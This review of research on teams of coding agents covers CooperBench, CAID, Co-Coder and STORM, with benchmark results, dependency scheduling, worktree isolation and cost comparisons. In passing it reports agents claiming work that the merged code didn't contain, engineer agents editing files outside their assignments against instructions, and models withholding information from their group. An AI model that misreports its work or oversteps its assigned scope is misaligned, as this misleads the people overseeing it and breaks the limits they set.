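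The later version adds a comparison with people, in which pairs of human developers solved about nine in ten tasks under the same coordination constraints and agents solved about three in ten. This suggests that splitting the work doesn't make the tasks unsolvable. But the people may have done better because they were better programmers or had more time, not because they coordinated better. A score for developers working alone would help separate these explanations. The abstract gives neither that score nor the number of pairs and tasks. If there were only ten tasks, nine successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 60% to 98%.

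Some of the tasks may also be faulty. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken, even though Khatua and colleagues had checked that every set of features had a working joint solution. If the excluded tasks were impossible to pass, GPT-5 would score about 67% alone and 39% in pairs on the rest. Both scores would be much higher than the published ones, but pairs would still succeed 42% less often than single agents. Broken tasks could explain the gap only if they were harder for pairs than for single agents.

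### Do newer models coordinate better?

In May 2026, the project behind the CooperBench benchmark (2026) published results for GPT-5.5 in the coding agent Codex. Single agents passed 56% of tasks and pairs passed 51%, a much smaller gap than GPT-5's. But these pairs could fetch each other's branches through a shared Git repository, and the agent software and merge procedure had also changed, so the improvement can't be credited to the new model alone.

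The agent software seems to affect coordination in particular. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5.5 working alone scored about the same in Codex (54%) as in a simpler program called mini-swe-agent (56%). In pairs, it scored 50% in Codex and 42% in mini-swe-agent. That is a drop of two tasks in Codex and seven in mini-swe-agent, and the five-task difference could easily be chance.

When agents could see each other's branches, 32% of pairs submitted identical patches. CooperBench attributes this to agents copying from each other until both had the same feature and the other feature was lost. Most failures still happened when the agents' patches were combined. In 72% of failed runs, the tests couldn't start, typically because the combined patch didn't apply or broke an import.

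The benchmark's standard pairs did worse than a single agent, but different software around the agents can close that gap. Du and colleagues tested pairs using Relic, their system in which agents propose rules after repeated problems and the surrounding software applies the rules they adopt. Those pairs solved 28 of 47 tasks, while a single agent with the same model solved 26.

A better model might also fail to cooperate even when it is able to. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) describes experiments, unrelated to code, in which agents were told to maximise the group's revenue and could share information without losing anything themselves. Several widely used models withheld it even though they understood the task. Explicit step-by-step protocols helped models that lacked the skill to cooperate, and a small bonus for sharing helped with those that withheld information. The agents in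 CooperBench talked readily, so withholding was probably not their main problem.

Diyi Yang, CooperBench's senior author, told Stanford HAI that social intelligence, not coding skill, is the key bottleneck. Khatua and colleagues recommend training models to collaborate, and argue that protocols imposed from outside hide the coordination problem without solving it. But people who need working software may not care whether the problem is solved or hidden. Relic let pairs of agents keep up with a single agent without any change to the model, and teams of GPT-5.5 agents with a designated lead, a shared task list and a shared scratchpad passed 61–62% of tasks, more than a single agent did.

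Checks that agents can run seem especially useful because they don't require trust. *CooperAgents* (CooperBench, June 2026) reported an experiment in which GPT-5.5 agents worked one after another, each starting from the previous agent's code. On 14 tasks with closely connected features, the second agent often broke the first one's feature. When each agent also had to leave a small test of its feature that the next agent's code had to pass, successes on these tasks rose from 5 to 8. Successes fell by one on each of two other sets of tasks, where the extra work brought no benefit. These numbers are very small and come from single runs.

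In a larger-scale study, Du and colleagues tested new GPT-5.6 Terra agents with and without rules that earlier teams had developed. The agents' work passed 25.4% of behavioural checks with no rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when software also applied them. The written rules accounted for more than half of the gain, so agents do make some use of what others tell them, but they did better when they weren't solely responsible for following the rules.

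## A central manager and non-overlapping assignments

The pairs in CooperBench had to coordinate by talking, and they mostly settled who would edit which lines. The usual alternative is to divide the work before anyone starts. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with preassigned work to teams that coordinated themselves. The median number of test failures was 4 for the preassigned teams and 19 for the self-coordinating teams. Agents in the self-coordinating teams often edited the same file at once and silently overwrote each other's work. These teams also gained less speed from working in parallel.

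A good division of the work is valuable, but in most real tasks the manager has to infer it from the code, and the engineers then have to keep to it.

### How CAID delegates work

Geng and Neubig tested a multi-agent system called CAID (Centralized Asynchronous Isolated Delegation) on Commit0-Lite and PaperBench. Each engineer agent has its own Git worktree, and finished branches are merged into the main branch.

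On a Commit0 library, the manager first checks the import statements to see which file uses which, collects the tests, and looks at which files the tests exercise. Some tests call functions that don't exist in any file. The manager adds a stub for each of these (an empty function with a description and a `pass` statement) and commits the stubs so that all the engineers start from the same base. Under its prompt, the manager may not write any of the missing code itself.

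The manager then builds a dependency graph G = (V, E). Each node in V is a unit of work, usually a file, and an edge (v_i, v_j) in E means that v_j depends on v_i. C_t is the set of units that the team has finished and merged into the main branch by round t. The manager may assign a unit only when it is ready:

Ready_t(v_j) ⇔ v_i ∈ C_t for every edge (v_i, v_j) in E

Everything the unit depends on must already be in the main branch. A file that is finished in one engineer's worktree but not yet merged doesn't count, because the next engineer's copy wouldn't contain it.

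Next, the manager divides the work into no more groups than there are engineers. It tries to balance the groups and keep closely connected files together. It normally assigns whole files, but it can split a very large file by giving different functions to different engineers. Within each group, it prioritizes work that lets tests run sooner or that other files depend on.

Each engineer receives its assignment in JSON, a text format that software can check. For the toy shop, an assignment might look like this:

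```
{
  "engineer_id": "engineer_1",
  "task_id": "cart-total",
  "file_path": "cart.py",
  "functions_to_implement": ["total"],
  "complexity": "simple",
  "instruction": "Add up a list of prices. parse_price in
                  prices.py turns each one into cents..."
}
```

The instruction summarises the relevant parts of the repository so that the engineer doesn't have to explore it again. After writing the code and running the relevant tests, the engineer commits its changes. After the merge, the manager updates the graph and either assigns that engineer another task or leaves it idle until one is ready.

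It matters that the manager responds to each engineer separately instead of waiting for all of them. Li and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for biological sequences. The main agent wrote the common code and then, after 17.5 minutes, divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents, assigning specific source files to each. It assumed the sub-agents had two hours and waited for the whole batch. Only two had reported back when time ran out, and the main agent never combined or tested the results. The program passed 92 of 440 tests. The assignments were sensible, but the plan left no time to combine the work.

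### The readiness rule on five files

Suppose the toy shop gains two files. `stock.py` counts the items in the warehouse and imports nothing. `orders.py` records a sale and imports both `cart.py` and `stock.py`. The graph now has five nodes and five edges:

```
prices.py -> cart.py        cart.py  -> orders.py
prices.py -> invoice.py     stock.py -> orders.py
cart.py   -> invoice.py
```

With two engineers, the rule releases the files in this order:

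| Merged so far | Ready and not yet started | What the engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | `prices.py`, `stock.py` | Engineer 1 writes `prices.py`, engineer 2 writes `stock.py` |
| `stock.py` | none | Engineer 2 waits, because `orders.py` also needs `cart.py` |
| `stock.py`, `prices.py` | `cart.py` | Engineer 1 writes `cart.py`, engineer 2 waits |
| `stock.py`, `prices.py`, `cart.py` | `invoice.py`, `orders.py` | Each engineer writes one |

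If each file takes about an hour, the team needs three hours and a single agent needs five. A third engineer wouldn't help, because `prices.py`, `cart.py` and `invoice.py` form a chain that someone has to write in order.

Circular dependencies need special treatment under this rule. If `prices.py` also imported something from `cart.py`, each file would have to wait for the other and neither would become ready. The manager has to treat the two files as one unit, so CAID prompts it to give circularly dependent files to the same engineer.

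The published prompts are looser than the formula. They include a note to the manager that an engineer may have to wait for others to complete a dependency. But they also require the manager to describe any other engineer's stub that an assigned function relies on, which would be unnecessary if every dependency had already been merged. A manager following these prompts could assign `cart.py` while `parse_price` was still empty. The engineer would then be working from a description of `parse_price`, and its tests of `total` would fail even if its own code was correct.

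### Ordering and grouping

Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, tested how much a team gains from good ordering and grouping. They ran GPT-5-mini three times on each of 28 Python projects. Every system started from the same model-written blueprint listing each file's functions, their types and the files it imports. On the harder set of 18 projects, a single agent passed 20.1% of tests. A team with one agent per file, all starting at once and able to message each other, passed 23.3% and cost 60% more.

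With one agent per file, the assignments had almost no overlap, and the agents also shared a list of function signatures, but this setup gained only three points. Yang, Nie and colleagues attribute the poor result to type mismatches between files that the agents wrote at the same time, as when a function returns a type that its caller doesn't expect.

Their own system, Co-Coder, passed 34.1%. It gives closely connected files to the same agent and releases each file once the files it imports are finished. This is much like CAID's readiness rule, but a shared task list applies it automatically. Co-Coder aims for a division P of the files that makes this sum small:

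T(P) = W(P) + α · C(P)

W(P) is the length of the longest chain of work, including files that wait only because their agent is busy with another. C(P) adds up the strength of every dependency that crosses from one agent to another, and α sets how costly such crossings are. For the five-file shop, suppose that each file takes one hour, each import has strength 1, and α is 0.2:

| Division of the files | W | C | T |
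|---|---|---|---|
| One agent writes all five | 5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| One agent per file | 3 | 5 | 4.0 |
| `prices.py`, `cart.py` and `invoice.py` for one agent, `stock.py` and `orders.py` for another | 3 | 1 | 3.2 |

The last two divisions are equally fast on paper, but the two-agent team has only one dependency to coordinate.

Co-Coder approximates the best division. Some files, such as shared utilities, are used throughout the project, so no grouping could keep them with everything that relies on them. If more than 40% of the other files import a file, it gets its own agent. Files that import more than 40% of the others go to a single agent that brings the parts together. A clustering algorithm groups the rest.

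The gain over a single agent was larger on projects with more dependencies per file (a correlation of 0.65 across 16 projects). Co-Coder was also about twice as fast as the single agent and cost 35% less. But it changed the grouping and the ordering together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. It also helps little when almost every file depends on almost every other, because all the files end up in one group and one agent writes everything.

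### Soft isolation

CAID combines a manager's plan with separate workspaces. Geng and Neubig also tested the manager's instructions alone, using a "soft isolation" version in which all the engineers shared one workspace. The manager assigned them non-overlapping files and explicitly warned them not to interfere with each other. Geng and Neubig used Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout.

| | Commit0-Lite score | Commit0-Lite iterations | PaperBench score | PaperBench iterations |
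|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53.1 | 84.5 | 57.2 | 66.8 |
| Team, soft isolation | 56.1 | 335.9 | 55.5 | 190.0 |
| Team, worktree isolation | 59.1 | 313.3 | 63.3 | 168.3 |

On the libraries, soft isolation improved on the single agent half as much as worktrees did, and on the papers it did slightly worse than the single agent. The worktree teams used fewer iterations than the soft-isolation teams on both benchmarks, so their advantage didn't come from doing more work.

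Geng and Neubig explain the difference by how much structure the manager can see. The manager can use a Commit0 library's files, imports and tests to divide the work sensibly, so delegation helps even in a shared workspace. A paper comes with no files, so the manager has to infer a plan from the text. Geng and Neubig conclude that sharing a workspace then causes miscoordination.

This reading is plausible, but an inferred plan can't be the whole problem, because the worktree team's manager also had to infer its plan, and that team had the best score. If the explanation is right, the damage comes from combining an uncertain plan with a shared workspace. This might happen because, under the prompts for papers, the manager isn't allowed to write skeleton files, so the engineers have to invent the file names and structure as they go. In a shared folder, they would do this among each other's half-finished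 files.

The evidence for the soft-isolation results is weak. Geng and Neubig report no repeat runs of this comparison and no significance test that includes soft isolation. Their tests of the worktree team against the single agent imply standard errors of about 2.1 points on the libraries and 3.4 on the papers. If soft isolation is about as variable, its gain of 3.0 points on the libraries is about 1.4 standard errors, and its loss of 1.7 points on the papers is half a standard error. Either could easily be due to chance. The gap of 7.8 points between soft isolation and worktrees on the papers is more convincing, at 2.3 standard errors.

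Averages over so few tasks are also fragile. An average difference of 1.7 points over 20 papers is a total of 34 points, and the single agent and the worktree team differed by 30 points on one paper alone, about a method called BBox. The same team's results can also vary widely between runs. Two CAID runs on the library minitorch passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests. When Liu and colleagues tried soft isolation with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gain on the libraries did not reappear. Soft isolation scored 65.4%, and the single agent scored 66.4%.

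So it isn't clear that instructions alone make a team better or worse than one agent on these benchmarks.

### Disjoint write sets and independent work

An engineer's write set is the set of files it changes. When a manager gives each engineer different files, it is trying to make their write sets disjoint, meaning that they have no file in common. For two engineers' work to be independent, neither may change a file that the other relies on either. With W for write sets and R for read sets, the full condition is:

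W₁ ∩ W₂ = ∅, W₁ ∩ R₂ = ∅ and R₁ ∩ W₂ = ∅

Non-overlapping assignments are meant to address only the first part. The two agents can safely read the same files, as long as nobody changes those files.

In the last stage of the five-file example, one engineer writes `invoice.py` and the other writes `orders.py`. Their write sets are disjoint, but both read `cart.py`. Suppose the engineer on `orders.py` finds that `total` returns 0 for an empty cart and changes it to return nothing so that empty orders are easier to spot. The other engineer's invoices now fail for empty carts, although nobody else has edited `invoice.py`.

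In STORM, as Liu and colleagues describe it, each engineer has a primary set of files that doesn't overlap with any other engineer's. But a task can require an engineer to read or change files outside that set, such as a shared utility. They conclude that disjoint assignment "reduces but does not eliminate conflicts".

The readiness rule reduces the danger because `cart.py` is finished and merged before any agent starts to rely on it. But a merged file can change again, and CAID's assignment format has a naming scheme for tasks that fix earlier work. If the manager assigns one agent to repair `total` while two others are using it, those two agents' work can be based on an outdated version even though the manager followed the rule.

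### Engineers who leave their assigned files

Engineers in CAID also have a good reason to stray from their assignments, because they must resolve every test failure they encounter before submitting their work. If the cause is in another engineer's file, the quickest way to comply is to edit that file. Under STORM's prompt, an engineer who finds a failure caused by another file or by a function it wasn't assigned should report it to the manager and move on instead of fixing it.

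In nearly all of STORM's failed runs, Liu and colleagues found both accepted edits outside a task's declared files and files that several tasks had changed. The engineers therefore often didn't follow the instruction, but this is weak evidence that their doing so caused the failures, because the paper doesn't report how often the same things happened in successful runs. Some of those edits may have been useful repairs.

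A main agent that creates its own sub-agents may not give them separate files. Of the 804 failures that Li and colleagues catalogued, 42 were collisions in a single file and 5 were collisions between tasks that spanned several files. In another 26, agents wrote to a workspace that had not been divided between them.

### Files that belong to nobody

Some files are hard to assign to a single agent because every agent's work affects them. In Python, the usual example is `__init__.py`, which often lists what a package makes public. An agent that adds a public function may need to add a line there. In the password checker zxcvbn, one of the projects in the Co-Coder experiments, `__init__.py` imports four of the other five files.

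CAID marks such files as restricted and tells engineers not to commit changes to them. This prevents collisions, but someone else then has to remember to make the update. When the task is to reproduce a paper, CAID's prompt assigns the script that reproduces the results to the manager, which writes it after the engineers have finished. Co-Coder's integrating agent has a similar job. Both approaches give the shared file an owner that works late enough to see what the others have produced.

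A required change can be missed when no agent is assigned to make it. In a Kimi Code run on the library icecream, the task required the package to export its metadata. The sub-agent responsible for the package files had no instruction to update the export list and returned `__init__.py` unchanged. The official tests still passed and did not reveal the omission.

A whole module can be missed in the same way. On a library called verifiers, Kimi Code's main agent assigned five sub-agents to parsers, utilities, documentation, example environments and a mock client. It didn't assign the core module, `verifiers/envs`, to any of them. One sub-agent reported that the missing classes prevented full testing, but the finished package still passed none of the official tests. Li and colleagues found only 16 cases of work without an owner, 2% of all failures, but the verifiers run shows how serious one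 can be. A check for overlapping assignments can't catch this, because assignments can leave something out without overlapping.

### Interfaces decided twice

Two engineers with separate files may still decide independently how the files fit together. When Kimi Code worked on the library python-fsutil, for example, one sub-agent wrote a function that returned a file's permissions as an integer, while another wrote tests that expected text such as `"755"`. Other tests assumed different function signatures. When the main agent first ran everything together, nine tests failed, and it had to reconcile the two versions.

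Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, created this kind of disagreement on purpose. Two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote different methods of the same Python class, without communicating, and software then joined the two halves. Across 51 classes, the experiment varied how much the agents knew about the intended design:

| | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions, naming the data structures | 88.6% | 58.2% |
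| Only function names and parameters | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Each method was written by one agent, so the assignments never overlapped. But the methods shared data, and a method that stores records in a list can't work with one that looks them up in a dictionary. More detailed descriptions helped the pairs a great deal, although the pairs still scored about 30 points below the single agent with both the least and the most detailed descriptions.

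Part of that gap arose because only the single agent could see the constructor, the code that creates the class's data structures. When Chacón Sartori showed the constructor to every agent in a second experiment, the gap shrank to 17.6 points with full descriptions and 13.0 with names and parameters only.

The remaining gap probably overstates the problem, because the prompts told one agent always to use lists and the other always to use dictionaries. Chacón Sartori argues that these instructions don't explain the gap, since it persisted when both agents could see the constructor. But the agents still had opposing instructions in that experiment, so it can't rule them out as the cause. A better test would use agents without opposing instructions. The result is good evidence that disjoint assignments don't prevent such a clash, but it tells us little about how often agents would clash without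 being given conflicting preferences.

Mismatched interfaces were rare in ordinary use. Li and colleagues recorded only 5 failures in which related parts lacked a shared contract. The sub-agents could often see each other's files, which may have let some adapt before a mismatch became serious.

A manager can reduce the risk by deciding the interface and including it in every relevant assignment. CAID does this only partly. The stubs in a Commit0 library already fix each function's name and parameters, and the manager describes what the functions should do. But CAID's prompts forbid code snippets and pseudo-code, so the manager has to explain data structures in prose. On papers, where there are no stubs, the ban on skeleton files removes the most obvious way to give every agent the same interface. This could be another reason delegation worked less well on papers under soft isolation. Letting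 the manager commit a skeleton first would be an easy way to test this.

### How often assignments overlap

Liu and colleagues measured how narrow and separate the assignments were in STORM's Commit0-Lite runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With up to four engineers, 91.4% of tasks covered a single file, but 50.0% of tasks showed signs of depending on other work, and 21.7% of first-round tasks overlapped another task's declared files. With up to eight engineers, 85.1% of tasks still covered a single file, but the first-round overlap rose to 35.1%.

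A task that covers one file is often still connected to another engineer's task. STORM's formal description also assumes that assignments don't overlap, which the manager didn't fully achieve. Some of the overlap was probably deliberate, since STORM's prompt, like CAID's, lets the manager split a large file by function. Engineers who share a file but work on separate functions may never interfere with each other.

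These are proxy measures that Liu and colleagues derived from each task's declared scope and the manager's reviews rather than a complete record of what each agent read and changed. The figures could be too high where a declared dependency never mattered, and too low where an engineer relied on or edited a file outside its scope without being noticed.

Across all the runs, first-round overlap correlated only weakly (0.28) with the share of work the manager rejected. Among runs with up to eight engineers, the correlation was 0.78. Liu and colleagues infer that extra engineers create contention once the manager can no longer find separate work for them. The correlations fit this explanation, although tightly connected libraries may instead produce both more overlap and more rejected work.

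Managers can sometimes spot the connections between files in advance. In one STORM run on jinja, the manager gave `utils.py` and `async_utils.py` to the same engineer and scheduled work on the files that use them around that task. The work on the two files passed its first review.

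## Isolated workspaces and branch-and-merge

Separate assignments protect a team only if the manager finds every connection between the files and the engineers keep to the plan. Branch-and-merge is more forgiving because each engineer edits a private copy of the repository on its own branch, and a stray edit can't damage anyone else's work until somebody merges it. Geng and Neubig built CAID around this method, and their experiments are the main test of it on language-model agents.

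### One CAID cycle

Take the five-file shop at the point where `prices.py`, `cart.py` and `stock.py` are finished, and two engineers are about to write `invoice.py` and `orders.py`.

By then the manager has set up the software environment and committed stubs for any missing functions, so every branch starts from a base that runs. Otherwise, two engineers might each write their own version of the same missing function, or waste time on test failures caused by a broken installation.

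Each engineer then gets a worktree. The Git commands would look roughly like this:

```
git worktree add -b engineer-1 ../engineer-1 main
git worktree add -b engineer-2 ../engineer-2 main
```

In an isolated workspace, the files an engineer agent has read can't change while it reasons, its tests never run against another agent's half-finished code, and its commits can't pick up changes that another agent has staged. Separate full clones of the repository would give the same protection, but *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* points out that they waste space and break the shared history.

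The engineer writes its code and runs the tests that import or mention the files it changed. If it can't tell which tests those are, it runs the whole suite or a small working part of the program. It has to fix every failure before submitting, which keeps code that is broken on its own out of the main branch.

The CAID engineer then commits, which signals to the manager that the task is finished. This is better than a message because some agents in CooperBench reported work that the merged code didn't contain, and their partners couldn't check. If an engineer stops without committing, the manager looks through the engineer's worktree and merges whatever is usable.

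Next, the manager merges the engineer's branch into main. Git combines changes to separate parts of a file, so the merge prevents the kind of lost update that erased the faster `parse_price` in the earlier example.

When two engineers change the same lines, Git reports a conflict, and the engineer whose commit caused it has to sort it out. Suppose both engineers find that `total` crashes on an empty cart:

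| Step | Engineer 1 (`invoice.py`) | Engineer 2 (`orders.py`) | `total` of an empty cart on main |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | makes `total` return 0 | makes `total` return `None` | crashes |
| 2 | commits, and the manager merges | still working | 0 |
| 3 | | commits, and the merge fails | 0 |
| 4 | | pulls main, keeps 0, adapts `orders.py`, reruns its tests and commits | 0 |
| 5 | | the manager merges | 0 |

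Engineer 2 resolves the conflict in its own worktree, so main never contains a half-resolved file. Engineer 2 still has its own change in context, but it has to work out from the code why engineer 1 chose 0.

Finally, the worktrees sync to the merged state so the next task doesn't start from an old version. Geng and Neubig list the command `git reset --hard HEAD` for this step. In a linked worktree, `HEAD` refers to that worktree's own branch, so a working implementation would have to name the main branch. The command also erases uncommitted changes, so engineers have another reason to commit first. The cycle repeats until everything is merged or the team reaches its limits.

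Under CAID's prompt for the libraries, the manager doesn't need to run tests itself, so the tests check each branch before the merge but not the combined code afterwards. The cycle can therefore miss semantic conflicts, in which two branches each pass their tests and merge cleanly but contradict each other.

Isolation also lets each copy fall behind. In the formula for stale writes, T was the time between reading a file and writing to it. With worktrees, T is the time between syncing and merging, which is much longer. But other agents don't change the copy during that time, and Git compares the versions at the end.

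### Results for three models

Geng and Neubig compared CAID with a single agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models, MiniMax 2.5 and GLM 4.7. The teams had four engineers for the Commit0-Lite libraries and two for the PaperBench papers.

| | Score, one agent | Score, team | Gain | p-value | Seconds, one agent / team | Cost, one agent / team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Libraries** | | | | | | |
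| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 6.0 | 0.006 | 693 / 1,583 | $1.9 / $8.1 |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 14.7 | 0.007 | 752 / 1,909 | $1.6 / $4.5 |
| GLM 4.7 | 42.8 | 46.5 | 3.6 | 0.095 | 871 / 1,388 | $2.5 / $7.3 |
| **Papers** | | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 6.1 | 0.046 | 1,804 / 2,080 | $3.3 / $9.3 |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 10.4 | 36.7 | 25.6 | <0.0001 | 2,525 / 2,999 | $1.1 / $2.6 |
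| GLM 4.7 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 7.4 | 0.034 | 1,178 / 1,449 | $2.8 / $4.7 |

The headline gains of 25.6 points on the papers and 14.7 on the libraries are MiniMax's. Claude, the strongest of the three, gained 6.1 and 6.0. The abstract and Geng's post on the OpenHands blog give MiniMax's gains as 26.7 and 14.3, which don't quite match the results for individual tasks. MiniMax's reported team score of 36.7 on the papers seems to be the average of the better of its solo and team runs, and the team runs alone average 36.1. Claude's team costs on individual papers average $6.5, not the reported $9.3.

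The p-values come from paired t-tests on the difference between the team's and the single agent's scores on each task. A p-value is how often chance alone would produce an average gain this large. GLM's gain on the libraries was not significant because its results varied so much. It gained 30.7 points on simpy and lost 10.5 on tinydb.

These tests are one-sided, so they test only for improvement, which is lenient for a method that could easily have made things worse. Two-sided tests would double the p-values, and the gains of Claude (0.09) and GLM (0.07) on the papers would no longer be significant at the usual 0.05 level. The firm results are MiniMax's on both benchmarks and Claude's on the libraries.

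Claude's team beat the single agent on ten of the 16 libraries, tied on three and did slightly worse on three. Five libraries accounted for nine-tenths of the total gain. On babel and jinja, two of the largest libraries, the team still passed only 1.5% and 5.1% of the tests. It did better on 13 of the papers and worse on seven, by as much as 18 points. The method therefore helps on average, but it's hard to predict whether it will help on a given task.

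MiniMax's large gain on the papers probably has little to do with preventing interference. Working alone, it scored zero on 13 of the 20 papers, and those 13 account for about 90% of its average gain. On the other seven, the team gained about seven points, similar to the gains of the other two models.

A time limit or uncommitted work may explain some of those zeros. No solo run on the papers lasted longer than 3,602 seconds, and six of MiniMax's stopped within two seconds of an hour, which looks like a time limit. Five of those six scored zero, while seven of MiniMax's team runs lasted longer than an hour. The task instructions also warn that grading deletes any file that isn't committed to Git. CAID makes engineers commit after every task, so a team would be less likely to lose all its work that way. Geng and Neubig don't explain the zeros, so both explanations are guesses.

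Liu and colleagues later got a less favourable result with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where a team using worktrees scored slightly below a single agent on the libraries.

### Is it just more computation?

Geng and Neubig argue that the team's results can't be explained just by its extra iterations, although Claude's team used 313 per library and the single agent used 85. Doubling the single agent's iteration limit hardly changed its scores, and it lowered MiniMax's score on the libraries and Claude's on the papers.

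That shows only that letting the same agent continue the same conversation doesn't reproduce the team's gain. It doesn't compare the two at equal cost. A better control would be to run the single agent several times. Claude cost $1.9 per library working alone, so four independent attempts would cost about $7.6, slightly less than one team run. Since agents on Commit0 can run the official tests, software could keep the attempt that passes the most. Geng and Neubig don't report this comparison.

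The soft-isolation comparison doesn't settle the matter either, because it sets one kind of team against another.

The most careful comparison at equal cost is Lyu, Yin and Zhang's *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026). They used Codex to build whole programs from scratch on two benchmarks whose tests are hidden from the agents. NL2Repo gives the agent a written specification of a Python library. ProgramBench also provides a working copy of the original program, which the agent can run but not read. They scored the work every five minutes and tracked its cost. The sub-agents shared one workspace, so the study doesn't test worktrees, but it does show what extra agents add.

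On randomly chosen tasks, sub-agents added about one to five points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, a single agent did as well or better. This held for three generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, on ProgramBench.

Sub-agents helped more on hard tasks, in large part because the single agent stopped too early. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent stopped as soon as its own checks passed, while many hidden tests still failed. Lyu, Yin and Zhang added an instruction to try out the original program's whole interface, then check every recorded behaviour before finishing. This raised the average score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%, compared with 8.8 points and 275% for sub-agents. The median gains were only 1.3 and 4.9 points, so a few tasks account for much of both average gains.

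This helps explain why doubling the iteration limit had so little effect. The agent needed prompting to keep checking, which a higher limit doesn't provide. Newer models seem to need less prompting. GPT-6.1 Sol worked alone for an average of 67 minutes before stopping, compared with 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the gain from sub-agents on the hard tasks shrank to 2.8 points.

A single agent can also benefit from starting afresh. Lyu, Yin and Zhang took the code from single-agent runs that had slowed down after 8 to 12 hours and continued each in two ways. One agent resumed the old conversation, while the other started with an empty conversation every three hours. The fresh agent was ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons but finished clearly higher in only one. In that comparison, the resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and six hours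 later it was still passing the same tests. CAID's engineers also begin with empty conversations, so some of the apparent benefit of isolated workspaces may come from the fresh start.

More computation and fresh starts don't fully explain the team's advantage. In very long runs on a program that displays differences between files, a team finished clearly ahead of a single agent at equal cost with both models tested. With GPT-5.6 Sol, even fresh sessions didn't close the gap. Lyu, Yin and Zhang suspect that the team's more modular code helped, since the single agent had put nearly everything in one file. On two other programs, the results were roughly equal or favoured the single agent. The three tasks were hand-picked and had only one or two runs each, so the results show that a team can have a real advantage but not how often it does.

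So the objection is at least partly right. Geng and Neubig show that their team did better than one agent with a larger allowance, but not that it did better than one agent with the same budget and a good reason to keep working.

### Why parallel work took longer

All six teams took longer than their single agents, and Claude's took more than twice as long on the libraries.

Geng and Neubig attribute this to integration, which is sequential and depends on tests. Every merge changes main, so the next branch has to merge with the new version. If it conflicts, its engineer has to pull the new version, resolve the conflict, test and resubmit, and by then main may have changed again. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that also gives each task a worktree and uses a repository lock to allow only one merge sequence at a time.

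A simple model shows how much a queue like this can cost. Suppose a project has k tasks, each with w minutes of work that engineers can do in parallel and m minutes of integration that has to happen one at a time. A single agent needs about kw minutes. A team can't finish in less than km minutes, because that is how long the integration takes, so:

speed-up ≤ kw / km = w / m

If a task takes ten minutes to write and four to integrate, a team of any size can be at most 2.5 times as fast as one engineer. CAID's readiness rule causes further delays because no engineer can start `invoice.py` until `cart.py` has been merged.

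But integration can't be the whole explanation, because the team also did much more work. On the libraries, it ran 3.7 times as many iterations as the single agent but completed them only 1.6 times as fast. If all iterations take equally long, four engineers working with perfect efficiency would have saved only about 50 seconds. On the papers, two engineers and a manager completed iterations 2.2 times as fast, which is good for a team of that size, but they needed 2.5 times as many.

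Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, divide the extra work into two parts. Re-exploration is the effort each worker spends rediscovering what the manager already knows. Alignment is the effort of making the separately written parts consistent. If subtask i takes time τᵢ, then:

serial time = Σ τᵢ

parallel time = max τᵢ + re-exploration + alignment

Suppose a manual has four chapters that take 10, 10, 10 and 30 minutes. One agent would finish them in 60 minutes. Four agents working in parallel would finish in 30, the time the longest chapter takes, but if they also lose 12 minutes to re-exploration and 20 to alignment, they would finish in 62.

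SquidAgent is designed to reduce both costs. Workers inherit the manager's conversation rather than a summary of it, and the manager writes down shared conventions before they start. The system runs subtasks in parallel only when it predicts a large enough saving. On nine coding, writing and planning tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, SquidAgent was 2.6 times as fast as ordinary Claude Code, with similar quality. On four of the tasks, removing the inherited conversation cut output per second by 28%, and removing the conventions cut it by 24%. Flow, an older system whose parallel workers use isolated worktrees, was slower than Claude Code in the same tests.

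CAID's manager summarises the repository for its engineers but can't include code snippets, so the engineers probably repeat some of its exploration. Giving them the manager's whole planning conversation might help. They would lose part of the fresh start that helped in the very long runs, although a planning conversation is much shorter than ten hours of debugging.

Teams of agents are often slower outside CAID too. Li and colleagues tested three coding products on five benchmarks, with and without parallel sub-agents, and sub-agents increased the average running time in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. Among the 366 cases solved both ways, the parallel run was faster in 28%, and at least a fifth faster in 13%.

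A team of agents can still be faster than a single agent when the parts are fairly independent. In Lyu, Yin and Zhang's experiment on NL2Repo, the team finished in 19 minutes on average and the single agent in 27, though the team cost 3.8 times as much. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so finished modules earn points early. The team took as long as the single agent on ProgramBench, which runs the whole program, so no tests pass until an agent has written the file that connects the modules.

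Co-Coder's doubling of speed also looks like an exception, but it isn't directly comparable with CAID's result. Yang, Nie and colleagues left testing out of their timings, whereas CAID's cycle includes it.

### One agent first, then a team?

Geng and Neubig conclude that it is better to use a team from the start than to try one agent first and call in a team only if it fails, even though a team costs more. They estimated the result of trying one agent first by taking the better of the single-agent and team runs on each task and adding their times and costs. With Claude on the papers, this raised the team's score from 63.3 to 66.8, but the time rose from 2,080 to 3,884 seconds. On the libraries, the score rose only from 59.1 to 59.5. Geng's blog post differs slightly, advising readers to try CAID once a single agent has stalled.

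The estimate slightly overstates the cost of trying a single agent first, because it includes a team run even where the single agent has already succeeded. Claude alone passed every test on three of the 16 libraries, and skipping the team on those three would have saved $13. But the solo attempts on all 16 cost about $30, so starting with the team was still cheaper.

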